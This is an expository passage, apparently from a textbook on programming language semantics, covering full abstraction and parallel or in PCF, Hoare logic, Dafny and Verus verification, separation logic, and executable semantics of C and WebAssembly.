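If ⟦C1⟧ = ⟦C2⟧, then C1 can replace C2 anywhere in any program without changing the results. The proof is by induction on the context, which is the program with a hole where C1 or C2 goes. Each clause of the semantics uses only the denotations of the parts, so filling the hole with either command gives the same denotation. By the agreement theorem, the two resulting programs have the same final states.

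Compilers often reorder independent instructions to keep a processor busy. For example, a compiler could swap the two assignments in the body of the division loop, r := r − b; q := q + 1. Neither assignment reads the variable that the other changes, so both orders denote the function that takes s to s[r ↦ s(r) − s(b), q ↦ s(q) + 1]. The loop's F depends on the body only through this function, so both versions of the loop have the same F and the same least fixed point, which proves them equivalent. An operational proof must also account for the intermediate states, which differ. Starting from q = 0, r = 7 and b = 2, the original order passes through q = 0 and r = 5, and the new order through q = 1 and r = 7.

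### Adequacy

Comparing results is harder in languages where functions are values, because nobody can observe a whole function at once. The standard language for studying this is PCF, a small functional language with natural numbers, truth values, functions, conditionals and a recursion operator, fix. PCF inspired the design of Standard ML and Haskell, according to *The Undecidability of Contextual Equivalence on PCF2* (Brenner, 2024).

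In the standard model, the type of numbers denotes the natural numbers with ⊥ added for computations that never end. A function type denotes the continuous functions between two domains, and fix f denotes the least fixed point of ⟦f⟧.

Two properties connect this model to PCF's evaluation rules. Soundness means that if a term t evaluates to a value v, then ⟦t⟧ = ⟦v⟧. Adequacy is the converse for numbers and truth values, so if ⟦t⟧ = ⟦v⟧, then t evaluates to v. Adequacy rules out a semantics that assigns the same object to every term, which would be compositional and sound but useless. *LCF Considered as a Programming Language* (Plotkin, 1977) proves both properties for PCF programs.

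Adequacy has to exclude functions because PCF doesn't evaluate inside a function body. For example, fun x. (fun y. y) x and fun x. x denote the same function, but the first is already a value, so it never evaluates to the second.

Lennon-Bertrand proves adequacy by defining a relation between denotations and terms and showing by induction that ⟦t⟧ is related to t. A number is related to the terms that evaluate to it, ⊥ is related to every term, and a function is related to a term if the two take related arguments to related results. The induction needs this stronger statement because knowing which function a term denotes is not enough to establish how the term behaves when a program applies it. For fix, the proof checks the relation for ⊥, then for each further approximation, and then for the limit.

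Two PCF terms t1 and t2 are contextually equivalent if replacing one with the other in a complete program never changes the number or truth value the program returns, or whether it returns one. Terms with equal denotations are always contextually equivalent. If a context filled with t1 evaluates to v, it denotes ⟦v⟧ by soundness. The same context filled with t2 also denotes ⟦v⟧ by compositionality, so it evaluates to v by adequacy.

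### Full abstraction and parallel or

A model is fully abstract if the converse also holds, so that contextually equivalent terms have equal denotations. Abramsky (2014), in *Axioms for Definability and Full Completeness*, credits the term to Robin Milner and calls the property "one of the few quality filters we have". The small language's model is fully abstract because if ⟦C1⟧ and ⟦C2⟧ differ, they differ at some state, and running both commands from that state exposes the difference.

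The standard model of PCF fails it, and Plotkin found the reason. The model contains a function called parallel or:

| por | true | false | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | true | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The function parallel or (por) returns true if either argument is true, even if the other never finishes. It is continuous, so it belongs to the model, but no PCF term denotes it, because PCF evaluates one thing at a time. A term for por would have to evaluate one argument first, and if that argument ran forever, the term would never reach the other.

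A pair of terms exploits the gap. Let Ω be a term that runs forever, and let b be either true or false:

```
T_b = fun f. if f true Ω then
               if f Ω true then
                 if f false false then Ω else b
               else Ω
             else Ω
```

T_b returns b only if its argument f passes three tests, and por is the only function in the model that passes all three. No PCF term denotes por, so T_true and T_false run forever on every argument a PCF program can supply. They are therefore contextually equivalent, but their denotations differ, because ⟦T_true⟧(por) is true and ⟦T_false⟧(por) is false.

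Despite this failure, an optimiser that exchanges only terms with equal denotations makes no invalid exchanges, though it misses some valid ones. Axioms based on the model may also be unable to prove a true equivalence, which Plotkin called "an unpleasant incompleteness phenomenon". He added that similar examples exist in Algol 60.

One fix is to add a parallel operation to PCF. Plotkin proved that the model becomes fully abstract with a conditional that evaluates its parts in parallel, and later work showed that adding parallel or (por) is enough. *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) describes parallel or as essentially the only obstacle to full abstraction.

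Changing the model instead proved much harder. Milner constructed a fully abstract model in 1977, but he built it from PCF's own syntax, so it explained little. Gérard Berry's model excluded por but included more complicated functions that PCF can't express. Game semantics provided the breakthrough in 1993. *Full Abstraction for PCF* (Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria, 2013) presents one version. Hyland and Ong, and separately Nickau, found very similar models at about the same time.

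In these models, a term denotes a strategy in a game between the program and its environment. The moves are questions, which request data, and answers, which supply it. For example, when the environment asks for the result of an ordinary "or" that evaluates its left argument first, the program asks for the left argument. If the answer is true, the program returns true. If it is false, the program asks for the right argument and returns whatever it receives. No strategy implements parallel or, because the program would have to ask for one argument first, and the environment might never answer.

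Strategies include some unwanted detail. A function that needs both arguments can evaluate either one first, which gives two strategies that no PCF context can distinguish. Abramsky and colleagues therefore finish by treating strategies as equal if no test distinguishes them, which makes the model fully abstract.

In 2001 Ralph Loader published a proof that no algorithm decides contextual equivalence, even for a fragment of PCF with truth values as its only data. So no fully abstract model of the fragment can let a computer calculate denotations and compare them. The standard model does allow this, because every type in the fragment has a finite domain there. The type of functions from truth values to truth values, for example, has 11 elements. A computer can therefore calculate any denotation in the standard model and, by adequacy, decide whether a program in the fragment ends.

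Loader's proof encodes an undecidable problem about rewriting strings as a problem about PCF terms. Brenner calls the proof long and intricate, divides it into four steps, and has checked all but the first in the proof assistant Rocq.

### Threads and memory

Swapping the assignments in the division loop is valid only if nothing else runs at the same time. Suppose q = 0, r = 7 and b = 2, and another thread executes x := r + b × q while the loop body runs once. The original body leaves x as 7 or 5, while the swapped body leaves it as 7 or 9. The two bodies denote the same function on states but behave differently alongside another thread, so a compositional semantics that uses only such functions cannot give a meaning to C1 ∥ C2. The denotation of a command must also record the intermediate states at which other threads can act. Nondeterministic choice alone needs a smaller change. A command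 can denote a function from a state to a set of possible final states, although combining such sets with ⊥ requires new kinds of domain.

Mutable memory complicates a denotational semantics even for single-threaded programs. In a course at ENS de Lyon, Clairambault and Riba compare a program that computes f(5) once and returns twice the result with one that computes f(5) + f(5). The programs are equivalent if f denotes a function from integers to integers, but not if f can access a global variable. Suppose f adds 1 to a counter that starts at 0 and returns the new value. The first program then returns 2, and the second returns 1 + 2 = 3. A correct denotation of f must therefore take the state as well as the argument, and return a new state as well as a result.

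Local variables are even harder to model. A block might create a new variable z with value 0, call a procedure P, and then loop forever if z is no longer 0. P was written outside the block and can't refer to z, so the block behaves exactly like P alone. But if P may denote any function on states, the model includes functions that change z, so the block and P have different denotations. As with parallel or, the model contains behaviour that no program has. One remedy is to give a procedure a separate denotation for each set of memory cells that might exist, and to require these denotations to be consistent when a program creates new cells. Another is game semantics, for which Abramsky lists fully abstract models of languages with references and with jumps out of nested calls.

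Side effects also make some automatic checks impossible. An algorithm can decide whether a program in PCF with finite data reaches a given point, and automatic verifiers for functional programs rely on this. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) gives simple proofs that the question becomes undecidable in four extensions of that language, and lists exceptions and references among the features that often have this effect.

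## Using an axiomatic semantics to prove a program correct

The operational rules give the result of one run at a time, whereas Hoare's rules let us prove statements about every run that starts in a given kind of state. Each statement is a triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds at the start and the program C finishes, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. P and Q are assertions, which are formulas about the program's variables.

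### Hoare's rules

Apart from the obvious rule for skip, Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, give these rules for the commands of the small language:

```
Skip         {P} skip {P}

Assign       {P[x := E]} x := E {P}

Seq          {P} C1 {R}    {R} C2 {Q}
             ------------------------
             {P} C1; C2 {Q}

If           {P and B} C1 {Q}    {P and not B} C2 {Q}
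             ----------------------------------------
             {P} if B then C1 else C2 {Q}

While        {P and B} C {P}
             ------------------------------
             {P} while B do C {P and not B}

Consequence  P implies P'    {P'} C {Q'}    Q' implies Q
             -------------------------------------------
             {P} C {Q}
```

The Assign rule works backwards, from the postcondition P to the precondition P[x := E], which is P with E in place of every x. Hoare reasoned that the assignment gives x the value E had beforehand, so whatever should hold of x afterwards must already hold of E. For example, if x has to be at most 10 after x := x + 1, then x + 1 has to be at most 10 before it.

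The forward rule most people guess first, {P} x := E {P and x = E}, is wrong because it would let us prove, from the precondition "true", that x = x + 1 holds after x := x + 1. A correct forward rule needs a name for the old value of x. Its postcondition is that for some y, P[x := y] holds and x = E[x := y]. The backward rule needs no extra name because x still holds its old value when the precondition applies.

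In the While rule, P is the loop invariant. If the body preserves P whenever B is true, then P still holds after any number of passes, including none. When the loop stops, P holds and B is false.

### Proving the division program

Let D be the division program. The precondition is a ≥ 0, and the postcondition is a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. For the invariant, call it I, we take a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0. The whole proof fits between the lines of the program:

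```
{a ≥ 0}
{a = 0 × b + a and a ≥ 0}
q := 0;
{a = q × b + a and a ≥ 0}
r := a;
{I}
while b ≤ r do (
    {I and b ≤ r}
    {a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0}
    r := r − b;
    {a = (q + 1) × b + r and r ≥ 0}
    q := q + 1
    {I}
)
{I and not b ≤ r}
{a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b}
```

Each assignment, with the assertions directly above and below it, is an instance of Assign. Where two assertions stand together, the upper one has to imply the lower one, and Consequence then connects them. This happens in three places:

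- At the start, a ≥ 0 has to imply that a = 0 × b + a and a ≥ 0, which it does.
- On each pass, suppose that I holds and b ≤ r. Then (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r = a, and r − b ≥ 0.
- At the end, I gives a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0, and because b ≤ r is false, r < b.

Hoare's proof did not need r ≥ 0 because his variables held only nonnegative integers. Like his specification, this one allows programs that change a and b. Adding a = A and b = B to both the precondition and the postcondition, where A and B are names that no command may use, excludes these programs.

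### Partial and total correctness

The proof does not depend on b being positive. When b = 0, the postcondition becomes 0 ≤ r < 0, which is impossible, but the triple is still true because the program never ends. We can also prove {a ≥ 0 and b = 0} D {false}, because adding b = 0 to the invariant makes the last assertion contradictory.

A triple read this way expresses partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that every run from a state satisfying P finishes. To prove it, one needs a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. Turing had already asked programmers for such a quantity in 1949. Apt and Olderog give a rule that adds two premises to While:

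```
{P and B} C {P}    {P and B and t = z} C {t < z}    P implies t ≥ 0
-------------------------------------------------------------------
{P} while B do C {P and not B}
```

Here t is an integer expression, and z is a variable that appears nowhere else and records the value of t before the pass. For the division loop, we can take t to be r and add b > 0 to the invariant. The loop doesn't change b, so it preserves the stronger invariant. If r = z before a pass, the new value, r − b, is less than z because b is positive. The invariant already includes r ≥ 0. D therefore finishes with the right answer whenever a ≥ 0 and b > 0. If b = 0, the second premise fails because r − 0 is not less than r.

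Another rule requires the quantity to fall by exactly 1 on each pass. For division, that means using the number of passes left, ⌊r/b⌋, instead of r.

### Weakest preconditions

Apart from the loop, the proof of D was mechanical: start at the end and substitute. In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra extended this backward reasoning to all commands. The weakest precondition wp(C, Q) holds in exactly the states from which C finishes with Q true:

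```
wp(skip, Q)    = Q
wp(x := E, Q)  = Q[x := E]
wp(C1; C2, Q)  = wp(C1, wp(C2, Q))
wp(if B then C1 else C2, Q)
               = (B implies wp(C1, Q)) and (not B implies wp(C2, Q))
```

For example, let C be "if x ≤ y then m := x else m := y" and let Q be "m ≤ x and m ≤ y". Then wp(C, Q) is the condition that if x ≤ y, then x ≤ x and x ≤ y, and otherwise y ≤ x and y ≤ y. This is true in every state, so C needs no precondition to establish Q.

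A triple {P} C {Q} holds for total correctness exactly when P implies wp(C, Q), so checking the program reduces to checking a formula. For a loop, however, wp(C, Q) is the condition that, for some n, the loop finishes after n passes with Q true, and there is no general way to turn that condition into a formula a solver can handle. Verification tools therefore require a loop invariant.

### How Dafny and Verus work

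Dafny is a programming language with specifications in its syntax. The division program looks like this:

```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires 0 <= a && 0 < b
  ensures a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0; r := a;
  while b <= r
    invariant a == q * b + r && 0 <= r
    decreases r
  {
    r := r - b; q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

The keywords "requires" and "ensures" introduce the precondition and postcondition, and "decreases" introduces the quantity that falls. A method can't assign to its inputs, so Dafny needs no names like A and B. According to the Dafny reference manual, the verifier runs as part of the compiler and relies on the SMT solver Z3 and on Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. *Lecture 25*, from a course that teaches Dafny, explains that Dafny uses weakest preconditions to combine the code, the specification and the proof into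 one large formula.

At a loop, the tool checks that the invariant holds on entry. It then discards everything it had established about q and r, the variables that the loop changes, and assumes only the invariant. From there it checks one pass through the body and, separately, the code after the loop. The resulting formulas are called verification conditions. For the pass through the division loop, the solver receives the negation of what it should prove:

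```
0 < b,   a = q × b + r,   0 ≤ r,   b ≤ r,   and at least one of
a ≠ (q + 1) × b + (r − b),   r − b < 0,   r − b ≥ r
```

No integers satisfy this, so the condition holds. If the programmer omits 0 < b, the values b = 0, q = 0 and a = r = 7 satisfy it, and Dafny reports that r might not decrease.

At a method call, the tool checks the precondition of the called method and assumes its postcondition, without looking at its body again. Recursive calls work the same way, under a rule Hoare published in 1971 that lets one assume, while proving a procedure's body, that the recursive calls meet the specification. This is sound because a run that finishes contains only finitely many nested calls, and the innermost one makes no further call. For partial correctness, a procedure that only calls itself meets every specification, because it never finishes. Proving total correctness again requires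 a quantity that falls with each call.

Verus does the same for programs in Rust. *Verus* (2023) describes how programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust itself, which lets the proofs use Rust's rules about which code may change a piece of memory. Verus' termination check is weaker than Dafny's. *Lightweight termination checking* explains that Verus by default requires a "decreases" clause for loops and recursive functions in executable code. The check assumes that every function this code calls also terminates, and programmers can switch it off.

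### What somebody still has to supply

The tool has to be given the specification, and usually the invariants too. An invariant can be true on every pass and still fail the tool's check. In the division program, q × b ≤ a always holds, but it fails as the only invariant because the check covers every state the invariant allows, including states that no run reaches. One such state is a = 7, b = 2, q = 3 and r = 100, where one more pass makes q × b equal to 8, which is more than a. Adding a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0 to the invariant excludes this state.

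Solvers also need help with some of the mathematics. The Verus guide notes that they usually can't do induction unaided, and suggests writing a recursive function whose postcondition states the induction hypothesis. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) verify a program that tests whether n is not prime by looking for divisors up to the square root of n. Automation proves 14 of the program's 15 verification conditions. The remaining one requires the theorem that a number greater than 1 is prime if it has no divisor between 2 and its integer square root.

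When the solver fails, the programmer adds intermediate assertions and watches how the error changes. Even after a proof succeeds, Dafny's documentation warns, it may stop working after a small change to the program, a new version of Dafny or a move to another platform. Language models now write many of these annotations (see "Having a language model write a program with its specification and proof").

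No tool or model can succeed on every program. The triple {true} C {false} holds exactly when C never finishes, so an algorithm that decided all triples would solve the halting problem, which is impossible for a language with while loops and unbounded integers. Deciding all triples is still impossible without loops, because no algorithm can decide all statements about integers with addition and multiplication.

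### Soundness

Hoare's rules are useful only if they agree with what programs do. Soundness means that if the rules prove {P} C {Q}, P is true in state s, and (C, s) ⇒ t, then Q is true in state t. The proof of soundness is by induction on the derivation of {P} C {Q}, with one case for each rule.

For Assign, let v be the value of E in s. Then P is true in s[x ↦ v] exactly when P[x := E] is true in s, because both mean that P holds in s when x has the value v. Seq and If follow from the big-step rules. For a loop L, we need a second induction, on the derivation of (L, s) ⇒ t. If the derivation ends with While-False, then t = s, so P still holds and B is false. If it ends with While-True, the body leads from s to a state s2. P is true in s2 by the premise of Hoare's rule, so the inner induction hypothesis applies to the rest of the run, from s2 to t.

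The rule of consequence relies on implications from ordinary mathematics, so the proof guarantees its conclusion only if those implications are true. For total correctness, the proof must also show that the loop finishes, which the loop does because each iteration decreases a nonnegative integer, and that can't continue forever.

### Relative completeness

The rules would be complete if they proved every true triple, but they don't prove even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. Assign gives the precondition 0 ≠ 1, but Consequence then requires the fact that "true" implies 0 ≠ 1, which no rule about programs proves. Adding axioms for arithmetic helps but can't make the rules complete, because no system of axioms that a computer can check proves all true statements of arithmetic.

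Stephen Cook separated the two problems in a paper published in 1978. He proved that Hoare's rules are relatively complete, meaning that they can prove every true triple about partial correctness under two conditions. We must be allowed to use every true implication between assertions without proving it, and the assertion language must be able to express all the intermediate conditions we need.

Loops are the hard case, and Apt and Olderog describe a simple choice of invariant. Let R say that if L, while B do C, finishes from the current state, it finishes with Q true. This is the weakest liberal precondition of L, where "liberal" means that running forever is allowed. R satisfies the conditions for an invariant:

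- If {P} L {Q} is true, P implies R by definition.
- If R and B hold and the body finishes, R holds again, because the rest of the run is a run of L that started in the new state.
- If R holds and B is false, L stops at once, so Q holds already.

By induction on the structure of the program, the rules prove {R and B} C {R}. The While and Consequence rules then give the triple. For the division loop, R is the invariant I when b > 0. When b ≤ 0, R is b ≤ r, the condition under which the loop never ends.

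The theorem shows that no rule is missing, but it is little help in finding invariants. In its general form, R only restates the problem, because it describes what the loop will do later.

### Pointers and separation logic

Hoare listed pointers among the features that would cause real difficulty. Suppose the small language also has memory cells with numbered addresses. Write [x] for the contents of the cell whose address is in x, and [x] := E for the command that stores a value there. If Assign applied to cells, it would prove:

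```
{[y] = 3} [x] := 7 {[y] = 3}
```

The postcondition doesn't contain [x], so substitution leaves it unchanged. But if x and y hold the same address, which is called aliasing, [y] is 7 afterwards. We could add x ≠ y to the precondition, but ten pointers would need 45 such conditions, and a linked list can have any number of cells.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed around 2000, builds the distinction into its assertions. The assertion x ↦ v describes a memory that consists of a single cell, with address x and contents v. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q says that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. The rule for storing a value mentions only one cell, and the frame rule adds the rest of memory:

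```
Store   {x ↦ v} [x] := E {x ↦ E}

Frame   {P} C {Q}
        -----------------      C assigns to no variable in R
        {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}
```

With two cells, Store gives {x ↦ 1} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}. Frame, with y ↦ 3 as R, then gives:

```
{x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 3}
```

The precondition already implies that x ≠ y. If the addresses were equal, the same cell would have to be in both parts, so the precondition would be false.

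The frame rule is sound because triples in separation logic are stronger than Hoare's. A command that starts in a memory satisfying P must not access any cell outside that memory, except cells it allocates itself. In operational terms, such an access would leave the program stuck, which a valid triple rules out. One can therefore verify a procedure using only the cells it touches and reuse the result in a program of any size.

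In Dafny, the programmer instead declares the sets of objects that a method may read or change. In the reference manual's linked-list example, every node has a variable, Repr, that holds the set of nodes from that node to the end of the list. The specification requires that a node not be in its successor's Repr, which rules out cycles. Repr is a ghost variable, so it exists only for the proof and the compiler leaves it out.

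Threads benefit from the same idea. If C1 needs only the memory in P1 and C2 only the memory in P2, they can't interfere, so one can verify them separately:

```
{P1} C1 {Q1}    {P2} C2 {Q2}
----------------------------      neither thread assigns to a
{P1 ∗ P2} C1 ∥ C2 {Q1 ∗ Q2}       variable that the other side uses
```

Threads that share memory need more than the simple rule. Older methods required checking that no step of one thread could make an assertion in the other thread's proof false. In concurrent separation logics, a lock can own some memory cells, and a thread that acquires the lock gains ownership of them. Iris, a well-known framework of this kind in the proof assistant Rocq, also lets users define new kinds of things that threads can own. For example, a thread can own its share of the increments to a common counter, which is enough to prove that two indivisible increments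 add 2.

### Verifiers with soundness proofs of their own

The soundness theorem covers the rules on paper, but not the tools that implement them. A tool such as Dafny is a large program that translates code into formulas, and an error in the translation could let a false triple pass. Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues (2026) say in *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* that such errors are relatively rare but do occur. Their framework, Loom, is used to build verifiers inside Lean and comes with a Lean proof that what these verifiers establish is true of the running program.

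In Loom, a program is an ordinary, executable Lean function. For instance, a command that changes the state is a function from a state to a result and a new state. To obtain wp(C, Q), Loom runs C symbolically and evaluates Q on the result and new state. For a bank withdrawal, balance := balance − amount, with the postcondition balance + amount = old, this gives (balance − amount) + amount = old. Assign gives the same precondition, but as an axiom, whereas Loom derives it from the definition of running the program. Loom has similar definitions for exceptions, endless loops and nondeterministic choice. If a language needs several of these, Loom combines the definitions and their soundness proofs automatically.

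In Loom, a run that never ends has the result "none". The verifier proves partial correctness if "none" counts as satisfying every postcondition, and total correctness if it counts as satisfying no postcondition. Hoare's While rule is unsound for total correctness, because a loop that does nothing forever preserves the invariant "true" and the rule would prove that it finishes. Loom therefore permits the rule only if a property that holds for all the finite approximations of a loop also holds for their limit. These approximations form a chain, like w₀, w₁, w₂, … in the denotational semantics.

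Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier built on Loom, first released in October 2025. When its automation fails, the user sees the remaining condition as an ordinary Lean theorem and can prove it by hand or with Lean's mathematical library. In *Velvet*, Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues compared the verifier with Dafny on 27 short programs with loops. Both tools proved 21 automatically and needed manual help with the same 6. Velvet took 3.67 times as long on average, but its manual proofs were 4.9 times shorter, mainly because Lean's library contained the necessary lemmas.

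Velvet doesn't yet support memory that several references share, so it can't handle a doubly linked list. It also accepts the results of external SMT solvers without checking them, although a library exists that rebuilds such results as Lean proofs. Only one program in the comparison depended on these unchecked results, since Lean's own automation handled the others. In *Foundational VeriFast*, Jacobs (2026) works on certifying the individual results of an existing verifier for C and Rust.

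### Failed proofs and empty ones

If an invariant is too weak, the postcondition check usually fails. If we leave r ≥ 0 out of the division invariant, the first two checks succeed and the third fails. The solver may then return the counterexample q = 4 and r = −1 for a = 7 and b = 2, a state that no run reaches. If a test run does reach the state in a counterexample, the invariant is false or the program is wrong.

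The more dangerous mistakes produce no error, and omitting a termination proof is one of them. Gladshtein and colleagues show a square-root program in Velvet whose loop contains only `i := i + 1`. Without that line, the loop never ends. Velvet's default mode checks only partial correctness, so the proof still succeeds, even with the postcondition "false". In the mode for total correctness, the proof fails, and the unproved condition shows that the quantity declared to decrease doesn't.

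A contradictory precondition has the same effect. If a method requires both a < b and b ≤ a, no call can satisfy the precondition, so every postcondition holds. In real programs the contradiction is harder to see because it is spread over several definitions. One test is to insert the assertion "false" at the start of the body, where it should fail if the precondition can be satisfied. Another is to find a concrete input that satisfies the precondition.

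Solvers can help find contradictory assumptions. When a solver finds that a set of formulas has no solution, it can often report an unsatisfiable core, a subset that also has no solution. If the core doesn't include the negated postcondition, the assumptions contradict one another and would prove any postcondition. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) uses cores to find such contradictions, along with redundant specifications and code that the proof never uses. Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option warns about the contradictions.

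Unused code is often a sign of a weak specification. Dafny (2023) points out that programmers could change such code arbitrarily and verification would still succeed. If the division method's postcondition were only 0 ≤ r < b, for example, the proof would need only the invariant r ≥ 0. Neither assignment to q would appear in any core, and the method could return any quotient.

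## Obtaining a semantics for a real language and testing it

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, lo and hi. Each pass computes the midpoint (lo + hi) / 2 and discards any fraction. If 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the midpoint lies between lo and hi, because lo + hi is at least 2 × lo and at most 2 × hi, and halving and rounding down both preserve the order.

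The program can fail on 32-bit integers. With lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000, which is above the signed maximum of 2,147,483,647. If addition wraps round, the sum becomes −794,967,296 and the midpoint −397,483,648, which is not a position in any array. In C, the addition has undefined behaviour. The expression lo + (hi − lo) / 2 gives 1,750,000,000 and never overflows for such inputs, because no intermediate result exceeds hi.

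Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof is about a language with unbounded integers. A proof about a C program needs the rules of C, which can be hard to guess. *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications* (Ellison and Roșu, 2012) gives three examples of multiplication on a machine with 16-bit integers. If a and b are ints with the value 1000, a * b overflows and is undefined. If they are unsigned ints with the same value, the result wraps round to 16,960. If they are signed chars with the value 100, C converts both to int before multiplying, so the result is 10,000, even though a signed char only goes up to 127.

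### From a standard to tested rules

Nobody gets all of this right by reading the standard once. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a subset of the language, and list what it leaves out.
2. Write the rules from the standard, clause by clause, and record which clause each rule comes from.
3. Make the rules executable, so that they work as an interpreter.
4. Run a conformance suite, a collection of programs with known results, and keep some of the programs back until the rules seem finished.
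5. Generate random programs and compare the results with those of existing implementations. The programs must avoid undefined behaviour, because otherwise two implementations may disagree without either being wrong.
6. Mechanise the metatheory, that is, prove general theorems such as type soundness in a proof assistant. A proof that fails often leads to a faulty rule.

Steps 4 and 5 find only the mistakes that a test triggers. Step 6 covers every program, but a language can be type-sound and still round −7 / 2 in the wrong direction. Processors (see "Proving properties of compiled machine code") and the intermediate code inside compilers (see "Proving that a compiler preserves meaning") also need tested rules.

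### C in 1,163 rules

Ellison and Roșu wrote their semantics in K, the system described earlier that turns rules into an interpreter. The semantics covers the 1999 version of C except for complex numbers and most of the standard library. Of its 1,163 rules, 505 are for declarations and types, 163 are for expressions, and only 77 are for statements, including loops and jumps. The sizes of the integer types are parameters, so a user can choose 16-bit or 32-bit ints.

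The resulting interpreter, kcc, runs from the command line like an ordinary compiler. Some earlier semantics of C existed only on paper. Another came with an interpreter, but Ellison and Roșu could not get it to compute the factorial of six.

Ellison and Roșu tested conformance with the GCC compiler's "torture tests". Of the 1,093 programs, they removed 267 that depended on a particular machine, on GCC's own extensions or on features outside their subset of C. By manual inspection they found another 50 that broke the rules of C, mostly through signed overflow or reading uninitialised memory, which left 776. They used about 30% of these to develop their semantic rules. Of the remaining 541, 514 (95%) passed on the first run. After further corrections, 770 of the 776 passed, compared with 768 for GCC, 771 for Intel's compiler and 763 for Clang. The 95% is the better guide to how well the rules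 would handle unfamiliar programs, because by the end all the tests had helped to shape the rules.

They also recorded which rules the tests used. The torture tests exercised 805 of the 887 core rules, and other programs raised this to 867. The torture tests never used a rule that converts large values to unsigned int, so they could not have exposed an error in it. Even high coverage is a weak check. For example, a division rule that rounds −7 / 2 the wrong way counts as covered once any test divides 7 by 2.

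When a program reaches undefined behaviour, kcc has no rule to apply, so it stops and reports where. It would stop at lo + hi in the midpoint program. One of Ellison and Roșu's example programs stores "hello" in an array of five characters, which leaves no room for the zero that must end a C string, and then copies the string. GCC compiles the program, which may appear to work, but kcc reports a read outside the array. K can also explore every evaluation order that C allows. For a program that computes f(1) + f(2), where f stores its argument in r, the search finds that r can end up as either 1 or 2. Hathhorn, Ellison and Roșu (2015) extended the work to the 2011 standard, with a checker that detects examples of all 77 categories of undefined behaviour in the core language.

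### Where the C standard is unclear

Rules taken from a standard can be no clearer than its text. In *Into the Depths of C*, Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues collected 85 questions about pointers and memory in C and wrote 196 test programs for them. They found that the C standard was unclear on 39 of the questions and that it differed significantly on 27 from what programmers rely on and what compilers do.

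One test declares two variables, y = 2 and x = 1, and makes a pointer p to the place just after x. If y is stored there, p holds the address of y. The program checks that the addresses match and writes 11 through p. If a pointer were just a number, y would now be 11. Compiled with GCC, the program prints 11 for the value at p and 2 for y. The standards committee has said that a compiler may take into account a pointer's provenance, meaning where it came from. Since p came from x, the write is undefined and GCC may assume that y hasn't changed. A semantics that treats addresses as plain numbers would therefore allow proofs of false statements about programs compiled with GCC.

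The C standard forbids comparing the addresses of two separate objects with <, but practice is sometimes more permissive. Memarian and colleagues surveyed 323 people, most of whom had experience with systems programming in C. Of those who answered the question, 60% said that such comparisons work in normal compilers, and a third knew of real code that relies on them. Anyone writing a semantics of C has to choose between the language the standard defines and the one used to write operating systems, and a proof under one may not hold under the other.

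For this reason, their own semantics, Cerberus, makes the memory model replaceable. It translates C into a small language, Core, in which every hidden check is explicit. For instance, the rule for the left shift e1 << e2 follows the standard's paragraph on that operator point by point. It tests whether the result fits its type and signals undefined behaviour if it doesn't. Someone who knows C but not formal semantics can compare the rule with the standard.

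Memarian and colleagues compared Cerberus with GCC on programs from Csmith, a random generator. The results agreed on 556 of 561 small programs, and the other five exceeded the time limit. Of 400 larger programs, Cerberus agreed with GCC on 316, ran out of time on 56 and failed on 6, while the remaining 22 never finished even when compiled with GCC. But the draft memory model behaved as intended on only 9 of the 196 tests about memory. Random programs that stay within well-defined C probably rarely depend on the questions experts disagree about, so agreement on them is little evidence that a semantics treats pointers correctly.

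### JavaScript and WebAssembly

JavaScript's standard is also in English, but it describes most operations as numbered algorithms in a regular style. *P4-SpecTec* (2026) explains that a tool called ESMeta uses this regularity to parse the prose and reconstruct it as algorithms that a machine can process. The English text stays authoritative, and nobody has to copy it into rules by hand. But the tool depends on the form of that document, so it would not work for P4, a language for programming network devices, which has no comparable standard. An extracted semantics also inherits any mistakes in the prose, so it needs the same tests as one written by hand.

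WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that web browsers run and that compilers for other languages produce. Its standard has always included formal rules, which are as binding as the prose. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) describes these rules as a small-step semantics with a sound type system. By then, researchers had already mechanised the semantics, the type system and the soundness proof, and the Working Group in charge of the standard required formal rules for every addition. The paper adds a big-step semantics, a machine-checked proof that it agrees with the official small-step semantics, and a Hoare-style program logic that is sound for the big-step semantics.

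Integer addition always wraps in Wasm, so the midpoint has a definite value. It is −397,483,648 with the signed division instruction and 1,750,000,000 with the unsigned one. If a compiler picks the wrong instruction, the resulting program is wrong, but its behavior is still defined.

People had to write the rules and the prose by hand and keep them consistent, which created a new source of error. The WasmCert project then translated the rules by hand a second time, for proof assistants, and fell behind as the language grew. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) describes the remedy, a small language called SpecTec in which people write each rule once in plain text. From this source, the SpecTec tool generates the mathematical rules and prose of the standard, definitions for the proof assistant Rocq, and an interpreter. The interpreter executes the same algorithms that the tool prints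 as prose, and it passed every applicable test in the Wasm test suite. While building SpecTec, its developers found numerous bugs in the handwritten prose, even though it had been transcribed directly from formal rules.

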